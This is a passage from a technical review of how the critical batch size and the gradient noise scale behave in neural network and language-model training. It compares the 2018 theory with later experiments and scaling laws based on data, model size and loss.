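|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 200 | 900 | 4.5 |
| SVHN, photographed house numbers | 500 | 4,000 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 900 | 2,000 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet | 15,000 | 30,000 | 2 |
| Autoencoder on SVHN | 40 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Variational autoencoder on SVHN | 200 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Billion Word, news text | 100,000 | 150,000 | 1.5 |
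| Atari, seven games | 400–8,000 | 1,000–20,000 | about 2.5 |
| Dota 2, one against one | 3,000,000 | 300,000 | 0.1 |
| Dota 2, five against five | over 8,000,000 (estimate) | 24,000,000 | not known |

The autoencoders compress an image and reconstruct it, and Dota 2 is a video game. The hyperbola fitted most of the data well, though less cleanly in some Atari games. The paper concludes that the noise scale predicts the critical batch size to an order of magnitude, across values from about 20 to over 10 million. This slightly overstates the agreement, since the noise scale is 20 times too low for both autoencoders. The highest value, for five-player Dota 2, is a lower bound taken from the batch size used by the team training a model on that game, because the full set of runs was too expensive.

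The agreement is still impressive for a formula with no adjustable constant. The formula explains why a game-playing agent can use batches thousands of times as large as a digit classifier can. It is much less useful for choosing a batch size, because with an error of a factor of ten either way, a prediction of 400,000 tokens could mean anything from 40,000 to 4 million.

Some of the disagreement may come from using B_simple instead of the full B_noise. For the SVHN classifier trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, the team also estimated B_noise by taking gradients from batches of different sizes, trying steps of many lengths along each one, and fitting the formula for ΔL_opt to the best improvement. This estimate predicted the critical batch size better than B_simple did. The choice of threshold matters too. Aach and colleagues also found the noise scale too high for a CIFAR-10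 classifier when they allowed a 20% overhead, but the gap largely closed under the 2018 definition.

The one language result was among the closest matches between critical batch size and noise scale. The model was a single-layer LSTM, a type of network that reads text one token at a time and was common before transformers. It was trained with Adam on sequences of only 20 tokens. Early in training, its critical batch size was about 700 tokens and its noise scale 1,000, and the averages over the run were 100,000 and 150,000. When the team varied the number and length of the sequences, both quantities depended mainly on the number of tokens in the batch, which is early support for counting batch size in tokens. LSTMs of three sizes also had roughly the same noise scale at the same loss, as predicted.

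Shallue and colleagues carried out a larger study at the same time, in which they counted the training steps needed to reach a fixed error on held-out data and did not measure gradient noise. They trained 168,160 models across 35 combinations of network, dataset and optimizer. For each batch size they retuned the learning rate, the momentum and any decay schedule, usually with 100 trials. Momentum adds a decaying sum of earlier gradients to the current one.

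In all 35 combinations, doubling the batch at first halved the number of steps, then saved less, and finally saved nothing. The hyperbola has the same shape, so the study supports the theory's first claim. Depending on the combination, perfect scaling ended at batches of between 16 and 8,192 examples, and the largest useful batch was between about 512 and 65,536. For text, an example was a sentence, which averaged about 20 tokens in one of the two text datasets. The study also found no evidence that larger batches make a model worse on new data, a possibility that the 2018 theory leaves open because it concerns only the training loss.

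OpenAI wrote that the noise scale appeared to explain much of this variation between tasks, but two findings don't fit easily. Momentum extended perfect scaling for a small image network on CIFAR-10 from a batch size of 16 to 256, yet neither noise-scale formula has a term for momentum. Narrow transformers could also benefit from larger batches than wide ones trained to the same error, although the theory predicts little difference at equal loss. Shallue and colleagues also objected on practical grounds that a critical batch size that depends on the current parameters changes during training, so nobody can compute one threshold for the whole problem in advance.

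### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation optimizes a single step, and McCandlish and colleagues warned that the best next step need not be the best for the whole run. In their experiments, both the LSTM with Adam and an SVHN classifier with plain gradient descent settled into a state where the average update was about twice as long as the best one in that direction. Under the quadratic formula, a step of twice the best length does not reduce the loss, but the loss kept falling. They explained that the parameters bounce back and forth across the steepest valleys while making slow progress in flatter directions. They expected this to distort the predicted progress per step more than the relative speed of different batch sizes.

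A model that follows many steps can account for this. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, treat the loss as a sum of independent valleys, each with its own curvature h and gradient variance c. With a fixed learning rate, the expected loss in one valley after t steps is

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell_t]=(1-\eta h)^{2t}\,\ell_0+\left[1-(1-\eta h)^{2t}\right]\frac{\eta c}{2B(2-\eta h)}$$

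The first term is the starting loss, which decays. The second approaches a floor where noise undoes the progress of each step. Reaching a target below the floor requires a lower learning rate or a larger batch. When batches are small, doubling B allows the learning rate to double at almost the same floor, which halves the number of steps. This ends when the learning rate nears 2/h in the sharpest valley, beyond which training diverges. Near that limit, a larger batch still lowers the floor but hardly speeds up the descent. The number of steps again shows perfect scaling followed by diminishing returns, without any assumption that each step is the best possible. *Understanding the Effects of Data Parallelism and Sparsity on Neural Network Training* (2020) also derives the relation between batch size and steps, but from known convergence rates of stochastic gradient methods.

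The valley model also explains why the useful batch size depends on the optimizer. The sharpest valley limits the learning rate, so progress is slowest along the flattest ones. Optimizers such as Adam rescale the gradient and can move faster along flat valleys, but they also amplify the noise there, which a larger batch reduces. Zhang, Li and colleagues predicted that such optimizers would have larger critical batch sizes. In their experiments, Adam and K-FAC, which estimates curvature explicitly, both had much larger critical batch sizes than gradient descent with momentum, as predicted.

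McCandlish and colleagues had tried adjusting the noise scale for Adam's rescaling, with mixed results. Naganuma and colleagues go further and replace the measure. Adam behaves somewhat like sign descent, which moves every parameter by the same distance and uses only the sign of its gradient. For sign descent they derive a lower bound on the expected improvement, which leads to the noise scale

$$B_{\text{sign}}=\left(\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i}{\sum_i|G_i|}\right)^2$$

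where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the gradient for parameter i. With the best learning rate, the guaranteed share of the maximum progress is (1 − √(B_sign/B))² for batches larger than B_sign. At four times this noise scale the guarantee is 25%, and at sixteen times it is 56%, whereas the formula for plain gradient descent gives 80% and 94% at the same multiples of its own noise scale. Since the new figures are lower bounds, actual progress may be better. They do show that half the maximum progress at B = B_noise is a result about one optimizer.

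Unequal curvature causes problems for large batches in language models too. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) raised the batch size of a partly trained model from about 128,000 tokens to two million. This led to a higher loss than keeping the small batch. They then applied small-batch updates in only the 768 sharpest of about 85 million directions, and large-batch updates in all the others. Over the next 8% of training, this removed between 35% and 59.5% of the gap in loss. Doing the same for 768 random directions changed the gap by at most 3%. B_simple doesn't account for curvature, so it gives the sharpest directions no extra weight.

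McCandlish and colleagues reported that B_simple and B_noise usually differ by only a small constant factor. Merrill and colleagues point out that a developer who wants a batch size in tokens has to know that factor, and that it may not be constant. In the transformers they tested, B_simple was far below the critical batch size.

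## Does measured gradient noise predict the limit in transformers?

The only language model in the 2018 experiments was a small LSTM, but developers soon applied the noise scale to transformers. OpenAI measured it while training GPT-3 in 2020 and used it to guide the batch size (Gray, Tiwari and colleagues, 2024, *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale*). Open-source training programs such as GPT-NeoX also compute it. Several follow-up papers looked for ways to measure the noise scale with less computation, but left open whether it gives the right batch size for a transformer trained with Adam.

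### Cheaper estimates

The usual method needs several processors, and its precision depends on how many there are. In *Efficient and Approximate Per-Example Gradient Norms for Gradient Noise Scale*, Gray, Samar and Hestness (2023) instead approximated the length of each example's gradient. They assumed that the activations, the numbers one layer passes to the next, follow a normal distribution. With this assumption the calculation takes little compute, and the results tracked the true lengths in practical settings.

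In their 2024 paper, Gray and colleagues replaced the approximation with an exact method. In a simulation, they found that, for the same amount of data, the estimate is most precise when the smaller of the two batches is as small as possible, and that the size of the larger batch makes no difference. They then worked out how to compute the gradient length for each sequence in the same pass as the gradient itself, and applied the method to every layer of a 111-million-parameter transformer.

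The team found that they could estimate the noise scale of the whole model from its normalization layers alone. These layers rescale the signals that pass between the larger layers, and they hold very few parameters. The noise scale of the whole model was about 1.4 times that of these layers, and the two rose and fell together. The team wrote GPU code that tracks only these layers without slowing training, and used the estimate to schedule a batch size that grew during training, which cut training time by 18%. They left out the factor of 1.4 because noise scale and critical batch size in the 2018 data agreed no more closely than that.

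They also repeated the 2018 experiment in which the noise scale was roughly proportional to B/η. The noise scale moved as predicted when they changed the learning rate partway through training, but not when they changed the batch size. Adam may explain part of this. When a gradient is mostly noise, Adam divides it by a quantity that shrinks in proportion to 1/√B, so a larger batch also makes the steps longer. The ratio then becomes √B/η, and quadrupling the batch has the same effect as halving the learning rate. The noise scale would still respond to batch size, but more weakly.

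### Branching from OLMo checkpoints

Merrill and colleagues tested the prediction directly on OLMo, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI with public weights and training data. They used models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and saved copies, called checkpoints, from many points in training. From each checkpoint they started several short runs, or branches. Each branch multiplied a base batch of 1,024 documents by some factor k and the learning rate by √k, the usual rule for Adam, and then trained on 2 billion tokens. With L_k as the smoothed loss at the end of a branch, the measured limit is the base batch times

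$$k^*=\max\{k:\;L_k\le L_j+0.01\ \text{ for every } j<k\}$$

Each document here is a sequence of 4,096 tokens, so the base batch has 4.2 million tokens. Suppose the branches at one to five times this size ended with losses of 2.700, 2.698, 2.701, 2.706 and 2.712. The last loss is 0.014 above the lowest, so k* is 4 and the limit is 16.8 million tokens. Merrill and colleagues treat this value as a lower bound and the next larger batch they tried as an upper bound, and they plot the geometric mean of the two.

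At both model sizes, the limit started near zero, rose quickly over roughly the first 50,000 steps, and leveled off around 4,096 documents, or 16.8 million tokens. For the smaller model, the estimate was 2,048 documents after 168 billion tokens and 4,096 after 503 billion. Late in training, the tested batch sizes extended to 8,192 documents, so the plateau is not an artifact of the range tested.

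The "near zero" figure for the start of training is less precise, because the smallest batch tested there was 64 documents, or 262,144 tokens. The smallest batch always passes, since there is no smaller one to compare it with. The true limit at that point could be a few hundred thousand tokens or far less.

Merrill and colleagues measured the noise scale at the checkpoints by comparing gradient lengths for one document and for 64 documents, averaged over 4,096 batches of text that the model had not seen. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude smaller than the measured limit at both model sizes. It followed a similar pattern over time for the 1-billion-parameter model, so a constant correction factor might have made it usable there, but the trend didn't match for the 7-billion-parameter model. They concluded that the noise scale is not a reliable substitute for measuring the limit.

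### How strict is the branching test?

The tolerance of 0.01 is arbitrary, as the paper acknowledges, and it becomes less strict as training proceeds. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that the loss falls as the number of tokens to the power −0.1. After 500 billion tokens, with a loss of 2.6, training on another 2 billion lowers the loss by about 0.001, a tenth of the tolerance. After 20 billion tokens, with a loss of 3, the same amount of training lowers it by about 0.03. At the very start, it lowers the loss by several units, which makes a tolerance of 0.01 extremely strict.

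Late in training, then, a branch that learned nothing would still pass if its loss didn't rise. In the 2018 theory, a run at the critical batch size makes half as much progress per token as a run with tiny batches. In this example, it would end up only 0.0005 behind, too little for the test to detect. Even a run with an infinitely large batch would be at most 0.001 behind. The branches that failed probably failed because the larger batch and higher learning rate pushed the loss up, rather than because they learned too slowly. Part of the measured rise in the limit may come from a fixed tolerance becoming more lenient as progress slows.

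Aach and colleagues think the criterion is closer to a "maximum stable batch size", the largest batch that can still recover a given loss, however many extra steps that takes. This is normally larger than the critical batch size.

The short window could, however, have made the measured limits too low. Two billion tokens is only about 119 steps at a batch size of 16.8 million tokens, and about 60 at twice that batch size. The loss jumps when the batch size changes, because the optimizer's running averages have to adjust, so some branches may have needed longer to recover. Merrill and colleagues accept that a longer window could give higher limits. They also scaled the learning rate by a rule instead of tuning it for each branch, and a better learning rate might have let larger batches pass.

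The method also assumes that a branch whose loss has recovered will stay level with the small-batch run afterward. A small lasting disadvantage could add up over hundreds of billions of tokens without showing in the window. The best evidence against this is a full run of the 1-billion-parameter model. Its batch size rose in stages to 16.8 million tokens, and it ended with a slightly lower loss than a small-batch run. That supports using large batches late in training, but it doesn't establish 16.8 million tokens as the critical size in the 2018 sense.

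### A narrower gap

Aach and colleagues compared measured gradient noise with the critical batch size, using a method closer to the original. They trained GPT-style transformers of 22 million to 1 billion parameters with AdamW, in 178 configurations of up to 20 billion tokens each. Batches ranged from 32,768 to 2.1 million tokens. For each batch size, they kept the best learning rate and counted the tokens needed to reach a series of target losses. They defined the critical batch size as the one that needed 20% more tokens than the smallest batch to reach the same loss.

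The noise scale followed the critical batch size as the loss fell, and both reached up to about a million tokens. The noise scale again underestimated the critical batch size, but by much less than in the OLMo experiment. It was too low whether the allowance for extra tokens was 10%, 30% or 50%, and the gap was smaller with smaller allowances.

Measured against the 2018 definition, the error is larger than this comparison suggests. On the theoretical curve, the batch size at which a run needs 20% more tokens than with the smallest batch is

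$$B_{20\%}=0.2\,B_{\text{crit}}+1.2\,B_{\text{smallest}}$$

If B_crit equaled a noise scale of 500,000 tokens, a sweep starting at 32,768 tokens should find a limit of about 139,000. A measured limit of 500,000 or more would imply a B_crit of at least 2.3 million, 4.6 times the noise scale. If the theoretical curve holds, the noise scale therefore seems to underestimate B_crit by a factor of around five or more for transformers of this size.

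The two papers' noise scales also differ, so the choice of criterion can't explain all of their disagreement. Two orders of magnitude below 16.8 million tokens is 168,000, whereas well-tuned runs in the newer dataset ended with noise scales between 500,000 and one million. The learning rate may be one reason. The newer runs lowered it to a tenth of its peak by the end, which raises the noise scale. The last OLMo checkpoint used for the smaller model came about a fifth of the way through a 4-trillion-token run, when the learning rate was still high.

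### Why the estimate is too low

The simplified noise scale assumes plain gradient descent and equal curvature in all directions, and Merrill and colleagues point out that neither assumption suits a transformer trained with Adam. An invented example with 1,001 parameters shows how large the effect can be. One parameter has a mean gradient of 1 and a variance of 20,000 per token. Each of the other thousand has a mean gradient of 0.001 and a variance of 4. The simplified noise scale is

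$$B_{\text{simple}}=\frac{20{,}000+1{,}000\times 4}{1+1{,}000\times 0.001^2}\approx 24{,}000$$

This value reflects mainly the one parameter with a large gradient. For Adam, which behaves somewhat like sign descent, the thousand small gradients matter much more. The noise scale that Naganuma and colleagues derived for sign descent gives

$$B_{\text{sign}}=\left(\frac{\sqrt{20{,}000}+1{,}000\times 2}{1+1{,}000\times 0.001}\right)^2\approx 1{,}150{,}000$$

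The same gradients thus give a figure 48 times as large. The two formulas are not directly comparable, because the second comes from a lower bound on progress, but the difference is in the direction the experiments found.

Language may produce this kind of imbalance more than other data. A few words make up much of any text, while most words are rare. Aach and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this skew creates very unequal curvature. The parameters for a rare word receive a useful gradient only when the word appears, so estimating that gradient well requires a large batch.

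The optimizer can also change the critical batch size without changing the noise scale much. In the 2018 data, models trained with Adam and with plain gradient descent had similar noise scales at the same loss, but Zhang, Li and colleagues found that Adam made much larger batches useful. If both findings carry over to transformers, a noise scale computed from raw gradients will underestimate the critical batch size for Adam, even if it is accurate for gradient descent.

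But Adam can't be the whole explanation, because Aach and colleagues also trained image classifiers with AdamW, and there the noise scale was too high. It was too low for models that generate images, as it was for language models. Aach and colleagues suggest that the assumption of equal curvature may fail to different degrees in different tasks. Their dataset can't be used to test a noise scale adjusted for Adam's rescaling, because they didn't record the optimizer's state during training.

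The learning rate adds a further error, but the nearly tenfold effect described earlier can't explain a gap of several orders of magnitude alone.

### The edge of stability

Another approach is to look for the limit in the curvature of the loss. In a valley with curvature h, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh. If ηh is 1.9, each step takes the parameter to the other side of the valley and 10% closer to the bottom, but if ηh is 2.1, it ends up 10% farther away, and after 50 steps the distance has grown 117-fold. Gradient descent on a quadratic loss is therefore stable only up to a curvature of 2/η.

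In 2021, Cohen and colleagues found that when neural networks are trained on the gradient of the full dataset, the largest curvature rises to near this threshold, 2/η, and then hovers there, while the loss keeps falling over longer periods. They called this the edge of stability. It resembles the 2018 observation that steps settled at about twice the best length, since the best learning rate for a valley of curvature h is 1/h, which is η/2 when the curvature is 2/η.

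In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to language models trained with AdamW on ordinary batches. At a checkpoint, they replaced the loss on each batch with its quadratic approximation, held Adam's rescaling constant, and compensated for directions in which the loss curves downward. They then simulated a few dozen steps at various multiples of the actual learning rate. The smallest multiple at which the parameters diverged is q, and training is at the edge of stability when q is between 0.9 and 1.1.

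How long a run stayed near the edge depended on its batch size. The team trained a 43-million-parameter model with batches of 256, 512 and 1,024 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 262,000, 524,000 and 1,049,000 tokens. At the two larger sizes, training stayed near the edge for most of the run. At the smallest, it was near the edge only at the first checkpoints, and from step 3,600 onward none of the learning rates they simulated caused a blow-up.

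They repeated the sweep on five text datasets and compared two thresholds for each. The first was the batch size at which the average q fell to 1.1. The second was the critical batch size, which they defined as the largest batch whose final loss was within 0.3% of the best in the sweep. The correlation between the two was 0.95. Both were highest for FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and lowest for OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical pages. The first threshold was below the critical batch size for two datasets and above it for the other three.

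Five points from one small model are weak evidence. For a correlation of 0.95 from five points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to nearly 1. Both thresholds came from the same runs, in which Cai and colleagues raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size instead of tuning it. If this rule makes the learning rate too high at a smaller batch size on one dataset than on another, both thresholds could be lower for that dataset.

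The valley model that Zhang, Li and colleagues used offers a plausible mechanism. In it, larger batches stop helping much once the learning rate nears the limit set by the sharpest valley. The critical batch size would then be roughly where curvature replaces noise as the main constraint, so finding it would require measuring curvature as well as noise.

The simulations also reveal a weakness in the derivation of the noise scale, which relies on a quadratic approximation of the loss. In one example, the approximation was stable at the actual learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times that rate, while real training was stable at both. Measuring the edge instead of the noise would also require a lot of compute. Each simulated step needs a Hessian-vector product, which takes about three times as much compute as a gradient, and testing one checkpoint requires well over a hundred of these products.

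## Does the critical batch size depend on data, model size or loss?

The critical batch size grows during training, as both the 2018 experiments and the OLMo branches showed. But in a single run, the loss falls as the number of tokens processed rises, so either could be the cause. Comparing models of different sizes doesn't resolve this, because larger models reach a lower loss on the same data and developers usually train them on more data. To distinguish the effects of data, model size and loss, experiments must change one factor at a time.

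### The loss law of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the critical batch size depends on the loss. They trained transformers to a range of target losses at different batch sizes, fitted the hyperbola from the 2018 theory, and plotted the critical batch size against the loss for two models of different sizes. Both models followed the same curve, which they described with a power law:

$$B_{\text{crit}}(L)=\frac{B_*}{L^{1/\alpha_B}},\qquad B_*\approx 2\times10^8\ \text{tokens},\quad \alpha_B\approx 0.21$$

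The exponent 1/α_B is about 4.8, so the critical batch size is very sensitive to the loss. At a loss of 4, the denominator is 736 and the critical batch size is about 272,000 tokens. At a loss of 3, the denominator is 187 and the critical batch size is 1.07 million tokens. The critical batch size doubles each time the loss falls by about 13%.

Under this law, model size affects the critical batch size only because larger models reach lower losses. Kaplan and colleagues also found that, with the best split of compute between model size and data, the loss scales as compute to the power −0.05. The critical batch size then grows as compute to the power 0.24, and the number of steps as compute to the power 0.03. With ten times the compute, the batch should grow by a factor of 1.7 and the number of steps by 7%.

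The law cannot hold at very low losses. The noise scale should become infinite as the loss approaches its minimum, which is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly, but the formula becomes infinite only at a loss of zero. Kaplan and colleagues chose this form because they saw no sign that their models were nearing the minimum. The constants depend on the tokenizer, since a tokenizer with longer tokens gives a higher loss per token. If a change of tokenizer raised every loss by 10%, the formula with the same constants would give a critical batch size 36% lower for an equally good model.

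### Holding data or model size fixed

Training a larger model on the same number of tokens can test the loss law, because the larger model ends with a lower loss and so should have a higher critical batch size. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison, and also varied the amount of data while keeping the model the same.

They trained transformers with 85 million, 151 million, 302 million, 604 million and 1.2 billion parameters on C4, a collection of web text, in sequences of 512 tokens. Batches ranged from 64 to 16,384 sequences, or about 33,000 to 8.4 million tokens. For each model, they set a target loss using a run with 256 sequences per batch, then counted the steps every other batch size needed to reach it.

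The learning-rate schedule makes such counts difficult. Developers normally lower the learning rate toward the end of training, which requires knowing in advance when the run will end. Zhang and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after a warmup and evaluated a running average of the parameters:

$$\xi_{t+1}=\tau\,\xi_t+(1-\tau)\,\theta_t$$

Here θ denotes the current parameters, ξ is the average, and τ determines how far back the average reaches. Averaging removes much of the noise that a falling learning rate would remove, so one run can continue until it reaches the target. In a test on the 151-million-parameter model, averaging worked about as well as the usual schedules.

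For each model they fitted the number of steps as

$$S=a+\frac{b}{B}$$

and defined the critical batch size as the one that needs 20% more tokens than the run with 256 sequences. They then compared three series of runs:

- In the first, data grew with model size, at about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio, known as the Chinchilla rule, gives roughly the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. The critical batch size grew as model size to the power 0.47.
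- In the second, every model from 151 million parameters upward trained to the loss it reached after 3.07 billion tokens. The exponent for model size fell to 0.087, so a model eight times as large had a critical batch size only 20% higher.
- In the third, the model had 302 million parameters throughout, and the data ranged from 1.7 to 24.6 billion tokens. The critical batch size again grew with an exponent of 0.47, or by a factor of 3.5 over this range.

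With the units that match their forecasts, and both quantities in single tokens, the rule for data is approximately

$$B_{20\%}\approx 17.8\,D^{0.47}$$

Doubling the data raises the critical batch size by 39%. Substituting 20 tokens per parameter into the rule from the first series gives nearly the same constant, so data alone can account for almost all the growth in that series. The curves for different models trained on equal amounts of data also overlapped. Quadrupling the size of the 151-million-parameter model by adding layers had the same effect as doing so by making it wider.

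The loss law predicts a larger effect of model size than Zhang and colleagues found. Schaipp quotes a refitted version of the Chinchilla formula for the loss, which with rounded constants is

$$L\approx 1.82+482\,N^{-0.348}+2085\,D^{-0.366}$$

For 3.07 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 3.21 with 151 million parameters and 2.86 with 1.2 billion. Under the 2020 loss law, the critical batch size would rise by 74% between these two models, compared with 20% in the experiment. The comparison is rough, because the formula comes from a different dataset. The growth factors, 1.74 and 1.20, also differ by less than a factor of two, and errors in tuning could blur a gap that small. Zhang and colleagues tuned the learning rate on the 151-million-parameter model and reused it for the others, although they retuned the averaging constants for every size.

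### A loss curve for every batch size

Bergsma and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a method that allows a normal learning-rate schedule. They trained about 400 models of 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters on SlimPajama, a cleaned text dataset, using sequences of 2,048 tokens and between 20 and 1,280 tokens of data per parameter. In each run, the learning rate rose over the first 10% of steps and then fell to zero. They tuned the weight decay in most of the smaller configurations.

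For one model size and one batch size, they trained on several amounts of data and fitted a curve to the final losses:

$$L_B(D)=E_N+\frac{c}{D^{\beta}}$$

E_N is the loss that a model of this size would approach with unlimited data. Inverting the curve gives the number of tokens this batch size needs to reach any chosen loss. Repeating this for each batch size gives pairs of tokens and steps, and fitting the 2018 hyperbola to those pairs gives the critical batch size. The method needs at least three runs per curve. The team used only target losses within or very near the measured range.

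The hyperbola fitted well except at very small batches, which needed more tokens than it predicts. Across model sizes, the critical batch size followed

$$B_{\text{crit}}=0.0471\,D_{\min}^{0.462}$$

in sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 96.5 × D_min^0.462 in tokens. D_min is the smallest number of tokens that can reach the target loss. When the team included larger runs in the fit, the exponent rose to about 0.5. The smallest model drifted below the line when trained on very large amounts of data, so the independence from model size is not exact.

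A check with 3.3 billion parameters used only two runs. One processed 23 tokens per parameter with 2,016 sequences per batch, and the other 30 tokens per parameter with 4,032 sequences. Their losses were almost equal, at 2.1688 and 2.1695. If both runs have the same D_min, the 2018 formula gives

$$B_{\text{crit}}=\frac{B_2-rB_1}{r-1}\approx 4{,}610\ \text{sequences},\qquad r=\frac{30}{23}$$

The estimated critical batch size is 9.4 million tokens, and the fitted law predicts 8.7 million. The match is less precise than it looks, because the estimate would have been 3,400 or 6,400 sequences if the second run had needed 5% more or fewer tokens to equal the first.

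Bergsma and colleagues also compared the law with an older result from training BERT, a model that fills in hidden words, on 85.2 billion tokens. For that much data, the law gives a critical batch size of about 12 million tokens. This is consistent with a report from the LAMB optimizer's developers, who found no further speedup when they doubled BERT's batch from 8.4 to 16.8 million tokens. However, BERT predicts only about 15% of the tokens it reads, so the match, which counts all tokens, may be partly luck.

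### Why loss and compute seemed to work

When Bergsma and colleagues plotted the critical batch size against the loss, the points did not fall on a single line. Points from models with the same number of tokens per parameter did fall roughly on a line, and the lines for different ratios were parallel. A short derivation shows why. Let r be the number of tokens per parameter, so that N = D/r, and suppose that the loss depends on model size and data with the same exponent α:

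$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^\alpha}+\frac{F}{D^\alpha}=E+\frac{A r^\alpha+F}{D^\alpha}$$

Solving for D and substituting it into B_crit = cD^m gives

$$B_{\text{crit}}=c\left(\frac{A r^\alpha+F}{L-E}\right)^{m/\alpha}$$

If the ratio of tokens to parameters, r = D/N, is fixed, the critical batch size is a power law in L − E, the gap between the loss and its lowest possible value, even though it depends only on the amount of data. A different r changes the coefficient of this power law. Because C = 6ND = 6D²/r, a critical batch size that grows as D^m also grows with compute as C^(m/2), or about C^0.23, as long as r stays fixed.

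The laws' predictions differ most for models with the same loss but very different amounts of data. The loss formula fitted by Bergsma and colleagues gives a loss of 2.6 both for a model with 150 million parameters trained on 90 billion tokens and for one with 2.1 billion parameters trained on 4.2 billion tokens. Their data law gives a critical batch size of 11.1 million tokens for the smaller model and 2.7 million for the larger one. The 2020 loss law gives 2.1 million for both.

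This does not explain why the two models in the 2020 study had the same critical batch size at equal loss, although the smaller one must have processed more tokens to get there. Two models are weak evidence compared with about 400, and the 2020 runs followed one long learning-rate schedule instead of ending at each target loss. Neither newer study repeated the 2020 method to test whether the schedule explains the difference.

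### Converting between the definitions

On identical data, the 20% threshold of Zhang and colleagues and the 2018 definition that Bergsma and colleagues use can differ by a factor of almost five. The conversion formula given earlier for a 20% threshold follows from the fitted step count. A run of a + b/B steps processes aB + b tokens, so the threshold is the batch size at which

$$aB+b=1.2\,(aB_{\text{opt}}+b)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad B_{20\%}=\frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{b}{a}+1.2\,B_{\text{opt}}$$

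In the 2018 theory, a is the minimum number of steps and b is the minimum amount of data, so b/a is B_crit. B_opt is the batch size used for comparison, which Zhang and colleagues set to 256 sequences because doubling the batch still halved the number of steps in that range, not because they had found the lowest loss there.

They published a and b for the models trained at about 20 tokens per parameter, so anyone can calculate both thresholds from the same fits. The table gives them in millions of tokens, next to the law from the other study:

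| Parameters | Training tokens | 20% threshold | B_crit from the same fit | B_crit from the law of Bergsma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million | 1.7 billion | 0.38 | 1.12 | 1.79 |
| 151 million | 3.1 billion | 0.49 | 1.66 | 2.33 |
| 302 million | 6.1 billion | 0.71 | 2.78 | 3.21 |
| 604 million | 12.3 billion | 0.97 | 4.05 | 4.42 |
| 1.2 billion | 24.6 billion | 1.30 | 5.70 | 6.09 |

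For the largest model, the two definitions give values that differ by a factor of 4.4 on the same data. When both studies use the same definition, their results differ by only 6%, which is close agreement given their different text, sequence lengths, schedules and weight decay. Bergsma and colleagues made a similar conversion by multiplying the other team's constant by five, but they took that constant to be in tokens and left out the B_opt term. They therefore concluded that the converted constant was 19% higher than their own.

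The conversion also changes the exponents. Because the term 1.2 B_opt adds the same 157,000 tokens to every 20% threshold, the threshold in the table grows as data to the power 0.47, while B_crit from the same fits grows as data to the power 0.62. The near match between 0.47 and 0.462, which Bergsma and colleagues call striking, is partly a coincidence, since the two exponents describe different thresholds. The conversion also raises the effect of an eightfold increase in model size from 20% to about 29%, still well below the 74% from the loss law.

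Zhang and colleagues give separate rules for allowances of 10% and 50%, with exponents of 0.48 and 0.44. At 3.1 billion tokens, the two rules differ by only 7%, whereas the equation above makes the 50% threshold more than three times the 10% one. Calculating other thresholds from a and b is safer than using those rules.

### Other models and optimizers

In *The Design Space of Tri-Modal Masked Diffusion Models*, Bethune, Turrisi and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in a different kind of model, which restores randomly hidden tokens in text, images and audio using the context on both sides. They adjusted Adam's settings for each batch size to keep the final loss nearly constant, then looked for the critical number of steps, below which the loss rises despite this adjustment.

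With 13 billion training tokens, the critical number of steps was the same for all the model sizes they tried, so the critical batch size was too. With the model held at 320 million parameters, the critical number of steps rose more slowly than the amount of data. If it grows as D^s, with s between 0 and 1, the critical batch size grows as

$$\frac{D}{D^{s}}=D^{1-s}$$

Bethune and colleagues don't report a value for the exponent s. A value of one half would match the results for ordinary language models. If training used more tokens, the number of steps and the batch size would then grow by the same factor.

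Schaipp approached the question by fitting one formula to the final losses of many AdamW runs, including those from the sweep by Li and colleagues described earlier:

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^\alpha}+\frac{F}{B^\beta}+\frac{G}{S^\gamma}$$

Setting the loss equal to the best loss for the same model and data gives the critical batch size. The model-size term appears on both sides of this equation and cancels. The best and critical batch sizes both grow as D^(γ/(β+γ)), or about D^0.57 with the fitted values. This agrees with the experiments, but it does not independently test whether model size matters, because the formula has no term in which model size and batch size interact.

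The constant in front of these power laws probably depends on the optimizer. Of the two sweeps near 10 billion tokens described earlier, the one by Bergsma and colleagues used AdamW, and a batch of 2.1 million tokens raised the loss by 0.029 above its lowest value. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* used an optimizer that keeps the weights on a hypersphere, and a batch of about the same size raised the loss by at most 0.004. Every batch in that second sweep was below the critical batch size, so we don't know how much higher the critical size was. The study also covered only one token budget, so we don't know whether the critical size grows with data at the same rate.

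### Two theories for two findings

Zhang and colleagues use results about very wide networks to explain why the critical batch size doesn't depend on model size. With suitable starting weights and learning rates, a network's training behavior approaches a fixed limit as its layers get wider. Their theorem covers plain gradient descent with a given batch size, number of steps, learning-rate schedule and data order. For any tolerance, all networks beyond some width have the same loss to within that tolerance. If this holds at every batch size, then all sufficiently wide networks need the same number of steps to reach a given loss, and so have the same critical batch size.

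The theorem gives no minimum width for the model, and it covers one batch size at a time. Zhang and colleagues expect a single width to suffice for all batch sizes, but they don't prove it. The theory applies most clearly where a larger model no longer improves the loss. In the experiments, larger models still reached lower losses on the same data, yet the critical batch size hardly changed. The theory makes that result plausible but doesn't fully explain it.

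For the growth with data, they analyze linear regression, which predicts a number y from a list of inputs x by multiplying each input by a weight. The inputs are Gaussian, the answers contain random noise, and plain gradient descent with a constant learning rate processes D examples once. The final answer is the average of the weights over all steps. The inputs vary by different amounts in different directions, and two power laws describe the problem:

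- The variance of the inputs in direction i is i^(−p), so later directions vary less and take longer to learn.
- Direction i contributes i^(−q) to the error at the start, so later directions also matter less.

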